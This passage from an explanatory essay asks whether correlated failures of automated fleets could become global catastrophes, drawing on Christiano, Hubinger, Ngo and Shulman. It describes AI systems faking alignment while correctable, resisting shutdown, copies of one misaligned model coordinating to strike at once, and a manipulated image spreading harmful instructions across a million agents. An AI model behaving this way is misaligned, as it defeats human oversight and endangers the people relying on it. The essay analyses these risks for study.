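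Grid operators could derive a cap from the N-1 rule by counting everything on one shared controller as a single component. They would then have to hold enough reserve to cover the loss of the largest fleet, or limit that fleet to what the existing reserve can cover. They would need to know who controls which devices. Britain's bill would help by requiring companies to notify the authorities when they control 300 MW, but the requirement would not cover manufacturers that only send updates.

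## Could a correlated failure become a global catastrophe?

A correlated failure could in principle become a global catastrophe, but probably not with the fleets that exist today. It would have to take away something people can't live without, in many countries at once, along with the means of repairing it. The most worrying arguments are about future AI systems that might have goals of their own and resist repair.

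### Where ordinary repair stops working

A reasonable threshold for a global catastrophe is harm so widespread or lasting that society can't recover through ordinary repair. Ordinary repair includes sending technicians, restoring older software, restarting power stations, and bringing in food and equipment from places that still have them.

Every failure so far has stayed well below this threshold. Most of Europe still had power during the Iberian blackout, and nearly all the computers that CrowdStrike's update crashed were running again within ten days. In both cases, the failure did not affect most of the people and tools needed for the repair.

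How long a repair takes can matter more than how many devices fail. Suppose driverless lorries deliver a country's food, the shops hold enough for five days, and a bad update stops every lorry. A two-day repair would leave some shelves poorly stocked, but a 25-day repair would leave the shops empty for 20 days. The repair could take that long if the engineers' cars run the same software, or if the spare parts are in a stopped lorry.

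If one country's lorries stopped, neighbouring countries could send food unless their lorries had stopped too. A power failure usually ends at the edge of the grid, but a software update can reach every continent in the same hour. It is therefore easier to imagine a worldwide failure starting in software than in the power system.

### Christiano's argument

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that society could come to depend on automated systems that all fail together, and could then be unable to recover. In his scenario, companies and governments begin by giving machine-learning systems more and more work because the systems do it well, although nobody fully understands how they reach their decisions.

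Training keeps whatever scores well on a measurable objective. Christiano worries that this could include systems that seek influence for its own sake, since such a system could do its job well in order to be given more responsibility. He doesn't know how often this would happen. One reason for hope is that training changes a system gradually, so it might acquire roughly the right goals before it is sophisticated enough to fake them.

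The first failures in Christiano's scenario are small, such as an automated company stealing money or a law-enforcement system defending itself when people try to shut it down. People deal with these cases and keep automating, until society could no longer recover from what he calls a "correlated automation failure". He expects the catastrophe to begin during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems respond badly and make conditions worse. Other systems then face situations unlike their training and fail too, and fear leads to human failures as well.

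This scenario combines an accident with something closer to a revolt. The accident is a larger version of what happened to Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power cut. The revolt requires systems with goals of their own. Such a system has a reason to behave well while people can still correct it, but loses that reason once they can't.

Christiano's claim that the damage would be permanent depends mostly on the systems revolting. He says a revolt differs from an ordinary accident mainly because powerful systems would remain afterwards, and people probably couldn't get rid of them. If the software were merely brittle, a society that relied on it might have a terrible few months, but no system would resist the repairs. Many people could still die in those months if food supplies or heating failed, so an accident alone might cross the threshold for a global catastrophe, but it would have to be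 much larger than any so far.

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, doubted in a comment on Christiano's essay that the systems would turn on people together. He argued that the most influential systems would have the most to lose from a catastrophe, so they might police each other. He added that society might already be unable to recover if every world leader launched a coup at once, but that this is unlikely because they have no strong way to coordinate. Wei Dai replied that strong coordination may not be necessary, citing China's warlord era, when many military commanders seized power for themselves without a common plan.

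Ngo thought coordination would be difficult if each system had about as much power as a company has now, and fairly easy if each had as much as a country. He later reread the essay and found it too vague about what would make a failure irrecoverable, such as whether AI would need to control armies or basic infrastructure. He also lowered his confidence in the scenario.

### Copies that share a goal

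An AI system is aligned if it tries to do what the people responsible for it want. In 2020, AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argued that the advanced systems in use at any time will probably all be aligned, or all misaligned, to about the same degree, which is a reason to expect that coordination would be easy.

His reasons are mostly economic. Training an advanced model costs far more than running it, so the company that trains the first one can afford to run many copies. Most other organisations will find it cheaper to license that model than to train their own. A government that insists on its own model will probably copy the method that worked, because a failed training run is so expensive. Developers will also use the first model to help build the next one, which may inherit its flaws. By the time more reckless developers can afford to build a similar model, the best models will be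 well ahead of it.

If Hubinger is right, Ngo's objection is much weaker. Copies of one misaligned model could all behave well until the best moment to stop, and there might be no warning. In a mixed population, a misaligned system might act too early because a system with different goals could replace it. A copy has less reason to act early, since its replacement would probably have similar goals.

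Uniformity could also reduce the risk of catastrophe. If the first advanced model is aligned, later ones probably will be too, so they won't have to compete with misaligned rivals. Hubinger also thought that similar systems would find it easier to cooperate, which makes destructive conflicts between AIs less likely. But this makes it more important to get the first model right, because if it is misaligned, there may be no chance to learn from the mistake.

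A critic of Hubinger agreed that the methods would be similar, but not that similar methods must produce similar goals. Companies adapt a base model to different jobs using different data, and a model's goals may depend heavily on that last stage. Humans are also built very much alike and still fail to cooperate, and even identical systems could come into conflict if each wanted something for itself. The critic also expected warnings despite uniformity, for example from a misaligned system too incompetent to hide its plans. Hubinger replied that adapting a sufficiently general model mostly changes which task the model does, without changing what it is ultimately trying to achieve.

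The market has moved partly in the direction Hubinger expected. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) observes that only well-resourced organisations can build the leading models, so a few similar models will probably power many AI agents. But it also notes that new developers have matched the leaders at lower cost, which makes a single dominant model less likely.

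### Robots that obey too well

Carl Shulman, another commenter on Christiano's essay, complained that it let readers picture an AI takeover without robot armies. He thought any effective army would be robotic by then. Christiano agreed that robot armies are an important part of the scenario, but expected people to lose control before robots could defeat a united humanity, because "there are easier ways to fail than to win a clean war." For example, military leaders might give an order that the machines ignore.

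Machines that obey an order soldiers would have refused could be just as dangerous. Seizing a country by force normally requires the cooperation of thousands of people. Suppose an attempt needs at least 60 of an army's 100 units, and each commander has an even chance of joining. If the commanders decide independently, at least 60 join only about 3% of the time. If all 100 units are robots running one model with an even chance of obeying, all 100 join half the time. Anyone who can rewrite the model's instructions may be able to make obedience certain.

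Refusal by some soldiers has always been a possible check on a coup, even though coups have succeeded with human soldiers and commanders watch one another rather than decide independently. A shared controller could remove that check without any technical fault. Digital signatures wouldn't prevent this, because an unlawful order can carry a valid signature.

Governments could keep part of this check by giving different forces separate controllers, requiring several people to approve certain orders, and keeping people in each unit who can switch its robots off. These measures would all slow an army down, which is a serious disadvantage in a war. Separate national systems would also limit the damage. Shulman could imagine a future in which AI systems have taken over some countries while people still control others and their robot armies.

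### Testing each step

A failure of civilian devices could become a global catastrophe only if one controller had a large share of something essential and enough authority over the machines to do harm. The machines would also have to fail at nearly the same time, their local safeguards would have to fail, and people would have to be unable to repair the damage.

The share is growing but is still small for AI models. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with contributions from more than 100 experts, warns that widespread reliance on a few models creates single points of failure. Among physical devices, the largest concentrations are still in update channels, such as those of the big inverter makers, rather than in AI models.

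A controller's share of all devices can also understate how much depends on it, as it did in the CrowdStrike outage. A model that ran only 5% of a country's vehicles could be very important if those vehicles delivered most of the country's medicines.

AI companies don't seem to treat correlated failure as one of their main dangers. Bengio and colleagues list the risks covered by twelve companies' safety frameworks, which explain how the companies will manage severe risks. Most of the frameworks cover biological or chemical weapons and cyberattacks, and some cover loss of control, but none lists the simultaneous failure of many deployed copies as a separate risk. Amazon's framework covers weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research, although the company has deployed a million robots. One reason is that the frameworks are about the most capable general models, which don't include a model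 that directs warehouse traffic.

How much authority a controller needs depends on the kind of harm. The controller would have to get past the thermal cut-out to make a heater overheat, but it needs no special authority to stop doing its job. If people rely on robots to move food, the robots can do enormous harm by standing still, and limits built into each device can't prevent that.

Simultaneous failures are well documented, but mainly when something affects all the devices at once, such as an update, a date or a change in grid frequency. A worldwide failure would need either a worldwide trigger or systems that choose when to fail, as Christiano and Hubinger fear.

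Failures could also spread from one AI system to the next. In a study by Gu and colleagues, described by Hammond and colleagues, a single manipulated image spread harmful instructions through an entire network of up to a million AI agents that exchange messages. The number of steps this took grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. If the number of affected agents doubles at each step, reaching a million takes 20 steps and reaching a billion takes only 30. Most cars and heaters don't act on messages from other devices, so this is not yet a realistic danger for them. It could become one for robots that share a language model and exchange messages.

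Local safeguards worked fairly well both in the attacks that cut off wind and solar farms and in the most detailed simulation of hijacked air conditioners. Engineers use several layers of protection, an approach called "defence in depth", so that one layer can work when another fails. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) points out that the approach's success depends on how correlated the layers' failures are. The paper is about methods for making AI safe, but the same applies to devices. If one company writes a robot's controller, its fallback and the program that checks both, a single misunderstanding could defeat all three.

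Bengio and colleagues also recommend layers of independent safeguards, but caution that these mainly address accidents, malfunctions and misuse, and may do less about risks that come from how a whole society uses AI. For example, a thermostat that works without the cloud can keep a house warm during an outage, but it doesn't fix a shortage of technicians in a country that stopped training them ten years earlier.

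The failure of recovery is the step with the least evidence. Even when repairs were slow because technicians had to visit each site, the technicians didn't depend on the broken devices. That could change as companies automate repair work, deliveries and the running of power stations, particularly if they all use the same few models. Hammond and colleagues want systems like these to fail gradually instead of in sudden cascades. They also suggest documenting which products depend on which models, because planning for a shared failure requires that information.

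### The sceptics' best replies

Machines vary much more than software does, which is a strong reason to doubt that a single accidental fault would stop them all. A delivery robot, a tractor and a heat pump have different bodies, sensors and power supplies, and they do different work. A mistake about traffic cones would not affect a heat pump. Even if one model ran all three, it would probably fail in only one of them at a time, and the other two could help people cope. This variety offers less protection against a failed login server or a hostile command, because neither depends on what a device's sensors detect. It can also slow recovery, since each kind of machine may need its own parts and technicians.

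Hammond and colleagues, who generally take these risks seriously, describe automated warehouses as highly controlled settings that don't suffer from the most severe risks. The largest fleet of AI-assisted robots works in such warehouses, so it is in one of the safer places for a correlated failure. People outside the building are not in the robots' way, and staff can stop all the robots on a floor.

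People can also go back to running things by hand, and they don't have to replace everything. Suppose a country moves its goods in 200,000 driverless lorries, and 20,000 people can still drive one. If the lorries still have steering wheels, those people could keep a tenth of the freight moving, which might be enough for food and medicine. But if a tenth of the drivers leave each year and nobody trains new ones, only about 7,000 will remain after ten years, and nobody will notice the loss while the driverless lorries are working.

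Some evidence suggests that skills can fade faster than that. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians became about 6% worse at detecting tumours without AI help after three months of working with it. They also cite an experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI system's mistake when the correction took extra effort. Neither study was about operating machines, and the clinicians kept most of their skill. But an operator who rarely has to act may be slower to notice a fault and to deal with it.

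The best reason for optimism is that people learn from smaller failures. Germany changed its solar installations before the 50.2 hertz rule caused a blackout, and CrowdStrike now releases its detection rules in stages. If smaller, similar failures usually come before large ones, engineers will get many chances to fix the cause before anything irreparable happens.

Christiano answers that handling small failures well may prevent the medium-sized ones that would have frightened people into doing more. This seems right for systems that hide their faults, but less convincing for ordinary bugs, where fixing the cause of a small failure often prevents a large one too. The bigger problem may be that people learn slowly. Data centres in Virginia had already dropped off the grid together twice when the largest such event happened in July 2026, and the first enforceable standards were still being written.

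### What are the odds?

In his essay, Christiano gives no probability for a correlated automation failure and writes that "any precise vision for catastrophe will necessarily be highly unlikely." In the comments, he adds that his median expectation is for people to align AI well enough to avoid catastrophe.

In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano guessed that a failure to align AI makes the future 10% or 20% worse in expectation. That figure allows for the chance that alignment succeeds. If people were certain to fail completely, he said, the loss would be close to 100%. The guess covers every way misaligned AI could harm the future, including many that don't involve physical devices, so it can't be used as an estimate of the risk from fleets of cars or robots.

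Bengio and colleagues report that AI companies' safety frameworks, unlike the approaches used in aviation and nuclear power, typically set no explicit numerical limits on risk.

Multiplying the probabilities of the five steps as if they were independent would underestimate the risk, because a world that relies heavily on one model would make every step more likely. If each step has a 10% chance and the steps are independent, the chance of all five happening is 1 in 100,000. Suppose instead that there is a 1 in 10 chance that the world relies heavily on one model, and that each step has a 50% chance in that world and about a 5.6% chance otherwise. The average for each step is still 10%, but the chance of all five is now about 1 in 320, some 300 times higher.

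Multiplying the five probabilities gives the wrong answer for the same reason that two programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Neither result estimates the real risk, because nobody has measured any of the probabilities.
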